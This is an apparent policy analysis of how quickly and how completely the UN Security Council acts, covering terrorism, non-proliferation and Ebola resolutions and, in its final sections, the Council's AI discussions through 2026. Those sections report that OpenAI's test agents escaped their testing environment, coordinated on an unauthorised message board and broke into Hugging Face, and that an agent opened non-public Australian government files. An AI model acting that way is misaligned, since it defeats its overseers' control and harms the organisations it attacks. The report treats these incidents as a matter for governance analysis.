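Binder and Golub (2020) studied that earlier stage with a much larger sample in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*. They measured how long civil conflicts took to reach the Council's agenda, meaning its first formal meeting on the conflict. Of the 276 episodes of fighting they followed between 1990 and the end of 2016, each with at least 25 deaths a year, just under 30 percent reached the agenda.

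Binder and Golub used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. It estimates the chance that something will happen at a given moment if it has not happened yet, and how different factors change that chance. Here the event was a Council meeting. Several ties to permanent members made one less likely:

- If one permanent member was allied with the country at war, the chance did not change for about six months, and was then 63 percent lower.
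- If two or more were allied with it, the chance was about 70 percent lower from the start.
- If a permanent member bordered the country, the chance was 80 percent lower.
- Large arms sales from permanent members also delayed a meeting.

By contrast, an increase of 212 civilian deaths in a year raised the chance of a meeting by about 67 percent. Deaths in battle had no clear effect. Alliances with elected members could also speed up a meeting. The chance roughly tripled if four or more of them were allied with the country.

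These findings support the culprit condition with far more evidence than eight cases can provide. They are especially strong support because the permanent members can't veto the agenda, and their influence is presumably greater where they do have a veto. But a civil war is different from a terrorist attack on New York or a global epidemic, and a meeting may not produce a resolution, so the study doesn't show how fast the Council will adopt one.

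*Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg, 2022) uses data on Security Council deliberations about armed conflicts from 1989 to 2019. In formal meetings, the Council discussed only 43 of the 84 countries that had armed conflict in that period. Conflicts in Sudan were on the agenda 244 times, but the equally long and deadly civil war in Sri Lanka was never on it. The paper also finds that deadlier conflicts get more attention, and that this tendency grew after 2005, when UN members endorsed a "responsibility to protect" populations from mass atrocities.

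Unlike earlier research, one study examined the permanent members separately. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were less likely to involve the Council in conflicts where their own core interests were at stake, perhaps because they had more alternatives. China and Russia were more likely to bring such conflicts to the Council.

The two studies' findings appear to conflict on how division among Council members affects the agenda. Binder and Golub found that conflicts reach the agenda more slowly when members have more diverse political preferences, while Lundgren and Klamberg found that conflicts are more likely to get there when members have divergent interests in them. Part of the explanation may be that Binder and Golub used general voting patterns in the General Assembly, while Lundgren and Klamberg looked at interests in the particular conflict. A government with a strong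 interest in a dispute has a reason to call a meeting, even if it expects no agreement. That would fit the votes on North Korea and space, where the Council held full public debates and adopted nothing.

Binder and Golub conclude that members' own interests and general disagreements seem to affect the Council's reaction more than the severity of a conflict does. Lundgren and Klamberg incorrectly summarise them as finding that the Council mainly reacts to severity.

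### Why a shock is rarely enough

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that makes governments pay attention to a problem. Most of the classic research is about the United States. John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews in Washington with people who worked on health and transport policy. He found that a crisis seldom changes policy by itself. It has more effect when people were already worried about the problem, experts have a proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. These opportunities to change policy tend to be short.

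Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) draws partly on hearing testimony to compare how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The effect of a disaster depended a lot on whether organised groups were ready to use it to argue for change. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, helped end a long deadlock over oil pollution law. Fewer groups were ready to use hurricanes in this way, and Congress tended to concentrate on relief.

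Much of this applies to the Council. The financing convention was ready when terrorists attacked in 2001, and the United States had spent three months preparing governments for a response to North Korea in 2006. But an oil company cannot veto Congress's response to its spill, while a state responsible for a disaster may be able to veto the Council's. A focusing event in the Council can therefore just as easily harden a disagreement. News of a possible Russian space weapon attracted attention, a treaty supported the case for action, and more than 60 governments called for it, but the Council adopted no resolution.

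### Could the permanent members still agree as they did in 2001?

Relations among the five permanent members are clearly worse than in 2001, but the five no longer divide neatly between Western countries and China and Russia. In February 2025 the United States proposed a short resolution that called for an end to the war in Ukraine without blaming Russia for the invasion. China and Russia voted for it, France and the United Kingdom abstained, and the Council adopted it as resolution 2774 by ten votes to none.

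The war in Gaza produced both vetoes and a major resolution in 2025. The United States vetoed ceasefire drafts in June and September, although the other fourteen members supported them. In November the Council adopted resolution 2803, an American text that endorsed Trump's plan for Gaza and authorised an international force there. China and Russia disliked parts of it but abstained, so it passed 13-0. Arab governments had supported the plan, which made a veto harder to justify.

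The permanent members also disagreed about sanctions the Council had already adopted. In September 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to restore UN sanctions. China and Russia said the move had no legal effect, and a binding resolution is less useful if two permanent members deny that it is in force.

None of these votes followed an attack on a permanent member, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen after one. The closest recent case is the March 2024 attack on a concert hall near Moscow, in which gunmen killed more than 140 people. Islamic State claimed responsibility, and the Council condemned the attack in a press statement the same day. But Russia soon suggested that Ukraine was involved, which Ukraine and the United States denied. Governments agreed on the perpetrators much more quickly after the September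 2001 attacks. The 2024 attack was also much smaller, and resolution 1373 already covered terrorism, so there was less need for a new resolution.

The Council is probably much less likely now than in 2001 to pass a unanimous binding resolution on a new subject within weeks. Doing so would require a culprit that none of the five permanent members wants to defend and facts that their governments can check for themselves. Resolution 2803 suggests that getting reluctant permanent members to abstain is a more realistic goal than getting all five to vote yes. But a permanent member that abstains has less reason to help enforce the resolution.

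## What did the fast resolutions leave out, and did it matter?

Resolutions 1373, 1540 and 2177 won every permanent member's vote partly because their sponsors left out difficult matters. The Council filled some of these gaps one to three years later.

| Missing element | Resolution | Later repair | Time after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights safeguards | 1373 | Resolution 1456, 20 January 2003 | Nearly 16 months |
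| Permanent staff | 1373 | Resolution 1535, 26 March 2004 | 30 months |
| Definition of terrorism | 1373 | Resolution 1566, 8 October 2004, without binding force | Just over 3 years |
| Power to inspect | 1373 and 1540 | None, only visits that the state agrees to | – |
| End date for the duties | 1373 and 1540 | None | – |
| Money | All three | No dedicated fund | – |

### Terrorism without a definition

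After resolution 1373, each government had to work out for itself what the Council meant by "terrorist acts". Human Rights Watch (2012) examined the counter-terrorism laws that 130 countries had passed or revised since the September 11 attacks. More than 130 laws used vague terms such as "public order" without properly defining them. Five laws did not specify what counted as a terrorist act at all.

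Broad wording lets prosecutors treat protest as terrorism. In 2007 El Salvador charged 13 people under its new terrorism law after they rallied against a plan to decentralise the water supply. They were accused of blocking roads and throwing rocks at police. A court dropped the charges the following February after an international outcry. Bahrain's 2006 law covers acts aimed at "damaging national unity". In June 2011 a special military court there convicted 21 opposition leaders of national security crimes, including terrorism. It gave eight of them life sentences, based partly on the 2006 law.

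The missing definition did not cause all of this. Azerbaijan's 1999 law already covered acts aimed at "undermining public security", and Uzbekistan had used vague offences against Muslims since the 1990s. A government that wants to jail its critics can usually find a law that lets it do so. Resolution 1373 mainly made such laws easier to defend, and Human Rights Watch reports that officials often cited it for that purpose.

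Martin Scheinin, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism from 2005, warned in *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (2010) that UN calls for strong action against "terrorism", however defined, could lend legitimacy to oppressive governments. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the UN but do not speak for it.

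The Council came close to a definition three years after resolution 1373. In September 2004 militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Russia proposed resolution 1566 partly in response. The Council adopted it unanimously on 8 October, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Acts Unanimously to Adopt Resolution Strongly Condemning Terrorism* (2004). The resolution describes criminal acts with three features:

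- The person intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
- The purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population or force a government or international organisation to do something.
- The act is already an offence under one of the existing terrorism treaties.

John Danforth, by then the US ambassador, said after the vote that "we sort of, you know, pussyfooted around this for a long time".

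But in this paragraph the Council only recalls that such acts are never justifiable and calls on states to prevent and punish them, so no government had to change its own definition to match. El Salvador and Bahrain passed their laws two years later. Ethiopia passed one in 2009, and Human Rights Watch warned that under it a peaceful protest that disrupts traffic might count as terrorism. The Council's wording did give critics a standard to apply. Human Rights Watch recommended that governments use Scheinin's definition, which has nearly the same elements.

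### Human rights as an afterthought

Resolution 1373 mentions human rights once, in a non-binding paragraph about refugee status. Scheinin points out that the General Assembly had already affirmed in 1995 that all measures against terrorism should conform strictly to international human rights standards. The drafters of resolution 1373 took whole phrases from the financing convention, so they could have borrowed this wording too. Including it probably wouldn't have lost them a vote.

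At least 51 countries had counter-terrorism laws before the September 11 attacks. Human Rights Watch found that more than 140 countries passed new laws or revised old ones in the following eleven years. Many of the laws let police search people without a warrant, hold suspects without outside contact or send them to special courts. In 2009 Navanethem Pillay, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said resolution 1373 had had "a very serious negative impact on human rights".

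The figure of 140 includes good laws as well as bad ones, and some governments were also responding to attacks at home or to American pressure. At least 15 protected peaceful dissent in their laws, so resolution 1373 allowed governments to write better laws if they wanted to. The figure is also the best available evidence that the resolution worked as its sponsor intended, because governments changed their laws and did not merely send in reports.

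The Council began to repair the omission in January 2003, when it called on states in resolution 1456 to ensure that their measures against terrorism complied with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law. It repeated the point in resolution 1624 of September 2005, but also called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism, which gave governments a new reason to restrict speech. The Counter-Terrorism Committee's staff got a human rights adviser in 2005, but the adviser could not advise the committee itself until 2006, more than four years after the committee started work.

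The General Assembly went further than the Security Council. By 2017, its regular resolution on human rights in counterterrorism had 23 subparagraphs of safeguards, according to Lawfare's *United Nations Backslides on Human Rights in Counterterrorism*. The article argues that the UN has since gone backwards.

A human rights clause in 2001 might not have prevented much harm. The Council included one in resolution 2178 of 2014, which required states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch later counted at least 47 countries that had passed laws on these "foreign terrorist fighters" since 2013, the largest wave since the immediate aftermath of 2001. It found that governments too often wrote or applied the new measures in ways that could erode the rule of law. A clause gives judges, opposition parties and UN experts something to cite, but it can do little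 where the courts obey the government.

Scheinin's successors also criticized the Council. Ben Emmerson wrote in a United Nations report that the "purely security-based approach" of resolution 1373 was inadequate and had sometimes been counterproductive. In Just Security's *The U.N. Security Council’s Outsized Role in Shaping Counter Terrorism Regulation*, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin described a new kind of "super legislative" resolution that lacks democratic control and transparency. She also wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that the space for civil society had been shrinking since 2001 and that this was "indisputably linked" to the expansion of security measures. "Indisputably" seems too strong, because governments also restrict independent groups for other reasons, but the cases from Bahrain and Ethiopia show such a link in some countries.

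### Staff, but no inspectors

For its first two and a half years, the Counter-Terrorism Committee relied on its members' diplomats and a small group of outside experts. The Council then gave it a permanent staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), in resolution 1535.

The committee's chair, the Spanish ambassador Inocencio Arias, explained the change at a press conference that day. According to the United Nations summary, he said that many states wanted to comply with resolution 1373 but "lacked the means", and that 48 or 49 had not answered the committee on time. Almost every state had filed a first report by then, so he was probably also counting states that had not answered the committee's follow-up questions on time.

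Arias hoped that the new director would separate the states that needed help from those that lacked the political will. He confirmed that the committee would put pressure on the second group by "naming names". But when a journalist asked which Middle Eastern countries had not cooperated, he replied that it was not for him to name names. He also could not foresee when the Council would punish a state for failing to comply.

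The new staff took time to start work. More than six months later, the UN Security Council was still asking the Secretary-General, in *Resolution 1566* (2004), to make CTED fully operational "as a matter of urgency".

CTED now visits countries, and the 1540 committee has its own group of experts. Neither can visit a country, or inspect a bank or laboratory there, without the government's consent. By 2022 more than 180 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 committee at least one report, but the reports mostly list the laws and controls a government says it has. An inspector would have to visit to find out whether customs officers would recognise a centrifuge part. The harm from leaving out compulsory inspections is therefore hard to measure, because without them nobody outside a government knows how large the gap is between its laws and its practice.

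### Duties that never expire

The Council can include review dates and end conditions in its resolutions. In 1992 it imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. McKeever (2021), in *Revisiting Security Council action on terrorism*, notes that the Council set a review date and that other states' duties would last only until it decided that Libya had complied. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 have no such provisions for their core duties.

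UN News' *UN rights expert says Security Council’s counter-terrorism measures lack legal basis* (2010) reported Scheinin's criticism of this. He wrote that whatever justification the Council had in September 2001, it could not present the same measures nine years later as a response to "a specific threat". He wanted the Council, by September 2011, to replace resolution 1373, the incitement resolution and the sanctions on al-Qaida and the Taliban with a single text outside Chapter VII. The Council did not do so, and the duties it imposed in 2001 are still in force 25 years later.

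The missing end date probably did less direct harm than the missing definition, because terrorism continued and most states would have needed rules on terrorist financing anyway. But an end date would have forced the Council to discuss the definition and the safeguards again. Without one, the wording stays in force unless the Council agrees on a replacement, which any permanent member can veto.

The history of the 1540 committee shows that an end date can also be dangerous. The Council first gave the committee a two-year term, extended it in stages, and in April 2011 extended it for ten years and asked for comprehensive reviews of how states were carrying out the resolution. The latest review was unfinished when the term ended in April 2021. The Council then approved two short extensions, first to February 2022 and then to November 2022 (Security Council Report, *UN Documents for Non-Proliferation*).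 The committee was to use the second extension to complete the review (United Nations, 2022).

That vote took place on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Council members complained about "a strictly technical rollover" and about how the committee had worked over the previous year (UN Security Council, 2022).

The longer renewal that November was harder to negotiate. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) says many of the disputes over the review returned in the talks on the mandate, and that Russia proposed a rival draft before withdrawing it. The Council then unanimously adopted resolution 2663, which keeps the committee and its experts until 30 November 2032. According to a United Nations (2022) press release, the committee must conduct a comprehensive review after five years and another before its mandate comes up for renewal.

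If the duties themselves had depended on these votes, one veto in 2022 could have ended every state's obligation under the resolution to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A mandatory review without automatic expiry would avoid that danger, but it would put less pressure on the members to agree on changes.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee has no end date, but CTED does. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025) describes a short American draft that extended CTED's mandate without changing its tasks or priorities. The Council adopted it unanimously on 29 December 2025 as resolution 2810, and CTED now continues until 5 January 2029. The video on the page for the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025) runs for less than six minutes. (The page's heading gives the extension as one year, but the description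 below it gives the 2029 date.)

### Orders without money

None of the three resolutions came with a fund. Arias said that the Counter-Terrorism Committee gave no assistance itself. It put countries that needed help in touch with an organisation or another government that could send experts on legislation, train border officials or speed up extradition. Assistance therefore depended on someone else being willing to pay.

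In resolution 1566 the Council asked a working group to consider an international fund for victims of terrorism and their families. The money might come from voluntary contributions, including assets seized from terrorists. Such a fund would not have helped a government that couldn't afford to train customs officers.

The lack of money also made it harder to judge compliance. A poor state that sent no report might have been unwilling, or might have had nobody able to write one, and the committee had no budget to offer help and find out which. Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) notes that CTED came up for renewal last year while the UN faced budget cuts.

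### Resolution 1530 and the wrong culprit

On the morning of 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. The Security Council met in New York about eleven hours later. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings* (2004), the meeting lasted from 12.35 p.m. to 12.40 p.m. In resolution 1530 the Council condemned the attacks as "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA", an armed organisation seeking independence for the Basque region of northern Spain. The bombers were Islamist militants, and ETA was not involved.

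Spain was an elected member of the Council that year and had asked for ETA's name in the text. Leopold (2004), reporting for Reuters, wrote that the other members could not check the claim and accepted Spain's word despite some hesitation. Negroponte, then the US ambassador, said his government had "no information to the contrary". The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, was more careful and named nobody.

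The Spanish government had a political reason to prefer ETA as the culprit. It faced an election three days later, which it lost, and an Islamist attack would have drawn attention to its unpopular support for the war in Iraq. *U.N. Loses Face Over Hurried Vote on Spain Bombing* (Deen, 2004) cites a report in the newspaper *El País* that the foreign minister had told embassies to use any opportunity to confirm ETA's responsibility.

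Arias then wrote to the Council that his government had been "firmly convinced" of ETA's guilt and that new evidence pointed to citizens of other countries. Scoop's *Spain Explains ETA Reference After Madrid Attack* summarises the letter. Deen notes that Arias did not apologise in it. He did apologise two weeks after the attack, at the press conference on CTED. "We were in shock, the emotion was high", he said, and Spain had "pushed the Council to do it". He maintained that his government had acted in good faith, and the published resolution still names ETA.

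O'Donnell (2006), in *Naming and Shaming*, asks whether states can manipulate the Council and what evidence it should need before it assigns responsibility. In this case, the Council required only the statement of one interested government. The 15-0 vote is weak evidence that the Council assigned responsibility correctly, because fourteen members were relying on the fifteenth.

Wrongly blaming ETA did limited practical damage because resolution 1530 imposed no new measures on the group. The resolution urged states to help find the perpetrators, so at worst it misdirected some of them for a few days. A sanctions resolution with the same error could have frozen innocent people's money or given another government an excuse to use force. The Council had avoided this risk on 12 September 2001 by condemning the previous day's attacks without naming anyone. It could have done the same in 2004 without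 losing any time.

### Ebola travel bans despite the Council's appeal

In resolution 2177, the Council asked states to follow the WHO's travel recommendations. Six months later, almost a third of the countries with usable data were still going beyond them.

Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015 and wrote to embassies when the information was unclear. They obtained usable data for 187 of the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations:

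- 43 countries (23 percent) refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola.
- Another 15 (8 percent) imposed other substantial restrictions, usually a medical certificate or compulsory quarantine.

Four of these 58 countries voted for resolution 2177 as members of the Security Council, and also co-sponsored it. Australia, Chad and Rwanda refused entry, and South Korea imposed quarantine. Australia suspended visa applications from citizens of the affected countries on 28 October 2014, forty days after the vote, but insisted that this was not a travel ban. None of the Council's permanent members is among the 58.

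Some of the measures made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a certificate stating that the traveller did not have Ebola, but the virus can take 21 days to cause symptoms and a test may miss it until the third day of illness.

Travel restrictions also made it harder to fight the outbreak. The medical article *Ebola* reports that incoming flights to Liberia fell from 27 a week to 6, and that the restrictions affected the delivery of essential medical supplies and health experts. The three presidents had complained about cancelled flights in August 2014, so some of this damage came before the Council acted.

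Rhymer and Speare measured compliance with the WHO's advice only once. Without a similar count from before the vote, we can't tell whether the resolution persuaded any government to lift its restrictions. The regulations also let states go beyond the WHO's advice in some circumstances, so some of the 58 may not have been breaking them. But the study shows that a unanimous vote, 134 co-sponsors and a threat determination did not bring general compliance with a request. A binding order might have done better, since many governments changed their laws after resolution 1373, but it would have been much harder to get through the Council.

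### May the Council legislate at all?

Some lawyers think the Council's more serious mistake was to write general rules at all. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that with resolution 1373 the Council had "enacted legislation" for the first time in history.

The legal objection is that states, by joining the UN, agreed to obey the Council only when it responds to particular threats, and a terrorist act that nobody has yet planned is not one. Matthew Happold, an international lawyer, argued along these lines in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers by imposing general duties with no time limit. Scheinin agreed, and told a General Assembly committee that both resolution 1373 and the al-Qaida sanctions were beyond the Council's legal powers (*ultra vires*). According to the UN summary, he added that this made the whole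 UN framework against terrorism less legitimate and therefore less effective.

Others were more favourable. In 2002 Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the Council's new role as a useful tool, provided the Council used it prudently, because treaties often take too long. Talmon took a middle position, accepting that the Council could legislate, but only about threats to peace and only as far as necessary. Ian Johnstone, another international lawyer, emphasised the discussion before a vote. In a passage quoted by McKeever, he wrote that democratic deliberation "can legitimize outcomes that serve collective interests, even when initiated by a hegemon". This defence suits resolution 1540 much better than resolution 1373. The sponsors revised 1540 three times and the wider membership debated it, whereas most governments first saw 1373 after the vote.

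The *ultra vires* argument has had little practical effect. No court has annulled either resolution, and states report to both committees. Defenders of Council legislation can appeal to accepted practice, as the International Court did over abstentions in 1971, but their case is weaker because so many governments objected to resolution 1540 in open debate.

Consent has become more important since 2014, when the Council responded to Islamic State with many new rules. McKeever, a UN legal officer writing in a personal capacity, lists sixteen terrorism resolutions from 2014 to 2019, seven of them under Chapter VII. Only 41 states sat on the Council in those six years. He gives the example of an international aviation standard for sending passengers' details before a flight. A government that finds the standard impracticable can opt out by notifying the International Civil Aviation Organization.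 In 2014 the Council called upon states to collect this information, and by 2017 it had required them to, although it acknowledged that many had not yet adopted the standard. McKeever concludes that the Council should make counter-terrorism law in this way only as an exception.

A defender of resolution 1373 can reply that it had to be vague to pass unanimously. Governments had argued for decades about whether people fighting foreign occupation could be terrorists. South Africa's 2004 law exempts some acts committed in a struggle for national liberation, and in 2010 the General Assembly was still negotiating a general terrorism convention. If the Council had tried to settle this question in September 2001, it would probably have needed months and might have failed.

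This explains well why the Council did not adopt a complete definition, but not why it included none at all. The 1999 financing convention, which most of the drafters' governments had signed, already described terrorist violence, and the Council later agreed unanimously on a similar description in resolution 1566. In 2001 it could have used the convention's description as a minimum core and left the disputed cases to each state. The explanation is even weaker for the omission of human rights, because a sentence on them was uncontroversial and the Council adopted one sixteen months later.

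Another defence of broad duties is that each state can adapt them to its own legal system. A country with a strong constitution could write a narrow law, and a small country could write a simple one. The evidence is mixed. Scheppele (2010) found that countries as different as Canada, Germany, Indonesia, China and Vanuatu passed strikingly similar laws after the September 11 attacks. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had little terrorism of its own, so its law probably owed more to outside pressure than to local needs. Human Rights Watch found that definitions of terrorism varied widely. Both findings can be right if governments copied the general structure of the laws but chose their own definitions. In that case, states used their freedom most in defining terrorism, where a common limit would have protected people best.

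## How has the Council handled AI so far?

The Security Council has never adopted a resolution on AI, and no member appears to have formally proposed one. It has discussed AI several times since July 2023 and has agreed on one related text, a presidential statement about science that doesn't mention AI. In mid-2026, AI agents built by an American company broke into the systems of another company and of the Australian government. The Council held a ministerial briefing that September but adopted no resolution.

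| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting | AI, hate speech and disinformation |
| October 2024 | Formal briefing | Scientific developments, mainly neurotechnology |
| December 2024 | Ministerial briefing | AI |
| April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting | Safe and inclusive AI |
| September 2025 | Open debate | AI and international peace and security |
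| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing | Risks of frontier AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Resolving conflict in an era of rapid technological change |

Only the October 2024 meeting is known to have produced an agreed text. Arria-formula meetings are informal gatherings that individual members organise, mostly to hear from experts and from states outside the Council.

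The Council has no permanent agenda item on AI and receives no regular reports about it. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that meetings on technology therefore depend on individual members, who often hold them during their month as president. The United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and France each arranged a formal meeting on AI in this way. Because these meetings took place when a president chose the topic, their dates are weak evidence of how quickly the Council would react to an AI emergency.

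### The presidential statement of October 2024

Switzerland, then an elected member, proposed the statement for a meeting called "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". The meeting focused on neurotechnology, such as implants that connect the brain to a computer. In March 2026, Security Council Report found that the statement was still the only text the Council had agreed to that treated technology as a subject in its own right.

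Security Council Report's *Briefing on "Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments"* (2024) describes the negotiations over the statement. Switzerland circulated a draft on 4 October, and members met once and then continued by email. They broke the silence procedure three times before a revised text passed on 21 October. The statement took seventeen days, as long as the Council took to adopt resolution 1373 after the September 11 attacks.

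The first draft invited the UN Secretary-General to consider scientific advances when his staff analysed conflicts and planned missions, to include them in reports on countries on the Council's agenda, and to brief the Council about them once a year. Switzerland removed this whole paragraph at the request of one member. References to humanitarian law, human rights law and the ethical use of science were also cut because one member objected. Security Council Report doesn't name the objector in either case. According to its 2026 study, the drafters also dropped references to expert advice, and to the need to anticipate the effects of science as well as take them into account.

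In its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the UN Security Council recognised that converging fields of science might bring "an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities and breakthroughs in the current decade". It also promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically, but only "where appropriate", in line with its mandate, and as far as they affect international peace and security.

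Security Council Report treats the statement as evidence that all five permanent members think science deserves more systematic attention from the Council. That is true, but they agreed to the statement only after removing every instruction that required action. The objector may have been an elected member rather than a permanent one, since a presidential statement needs consensus.

### The open debate of September 2025

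South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the first open debate on AI, in which states outside the Council could also speak. The opening speeches are in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript. Secretary-General Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

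Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, told the Council that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years if current trends continued. He said scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions, and that humanity could permanently lose control of them. He wanted more research on verification, because countries that distrust each other will not accept an agreement they cannot check.

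According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Council members broadly agreed that misuse of AI could threaten international peace, but disagreed about what the Council should do. Slovenia wanted regular briefings from the Secretary-General. Singapore, which was not on the Council, thought the Council could coordinate responses to conflicts that AI had made worse. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums.

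On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to keep following the implications of AI for the Council's work. The Stimson Center thinks the statement's careful wording leaves room for members to monitor the risks without arguing about who should govern AI. But only four of the fifteen members signed it, France was the only permanent member to do so, and Slovenia's term on the Council ended that day.

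### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes how the agents got out of their testing environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

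METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The Australian case became public on the day of the Council's briefing. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and opened public and non-public files. The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a government database of health statistics.

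Both incidents were at least partial losses of control, because the agents did things that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI contained the July attackers once it had identified them, so that incident was less serious than one in which nobody can stop the system. Neither incident is known to have killed or injured anyone.

### What the Council heard on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the briefing. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the main aim was to "shine a light" on the practical risks of AI losing control. The diplomat feared that algorithms interacting with one another might one day start a war.

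The briefers included Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incidents; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another leading American AI company. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, spoke for the victim. He said his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

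Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Altman wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to evaluate models and verify compliance. He also called for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

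All three therefore wanted governments to learn about incidents sooner. According to reports, none asked the Council to order this. Altman and Amodei run companies that would have to comply with the standards they proposed, so their support is useful evidence that the industry could accept some rules. But common standards might also suit large companies that can afford to meet them, and neither man can commit his government.

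### The permanent members' positions

| Permanent member | General position on AI rules | Position on the Council's role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes global governance | Share best practices |
| China | Wants stronger regulation and cooperation | Has asked it to give priority to terrorist misuse |
| Russia | Prefers broad forums and specialised processes | Doubts that AI as a theme is within its mandate |
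| France | Wants an international framework | Should complement other UN work |
| United Kingdom | Says safety can't be left to companies | Started the Council's formal meetings on AI |

#### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the September 2026 meeting that rapid progress in AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new global structures. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quotes him saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He wanted the Council and similar bodies to help countries build their own expertise by sharing best practices.

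The American position was different two years earlier. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired the December 2024 meeting. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, British deputy ambassador James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI. President Trump took office the following month, and in September 2026 he told the Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Opposition to global rules is therefore the current administration's policy, and a later one might change it.

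Even this administration allows some exceptions. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working with international partners on some issues, and that American officials were still talking to allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats. But coordination among allies would leave out China and Russia, either of which could veto a Council resolution.

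#### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also said that technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". At the 2025 debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

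China also complains about access to technology. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs to obstruct others' progress, the South China Morning Post reported. Fu made a similar accusation three years later. To satisfy China, a resolution might therefore have to cover equal access to AI as well as safety, which would give the United States another reason to oppose it.

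It is also unclear whether China wants the Council to make the rules. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in 2024, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and preferred other forums.

#### Russia

Russia has objected most clearly to the Council's involvement in AI. In September 2025 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate. According to Security Council Report, Russia wants broader and more inclusive forums to handle the subject and worries that the Council might pre-empt existing talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

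Russia has also argued that cyberattacks are extremely hard to trace, so discussing them in the Council could become an "exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". This is a fair concern about many cyberattacks, but it does not apply well to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers. Russia's doubt about the Council's mandate is harder to answer, because the Council has never decided when an AI system becomes a threat to the peace. Still, Russia does not object to every Council text on technology, since it accepted the 2024 presidential statement.

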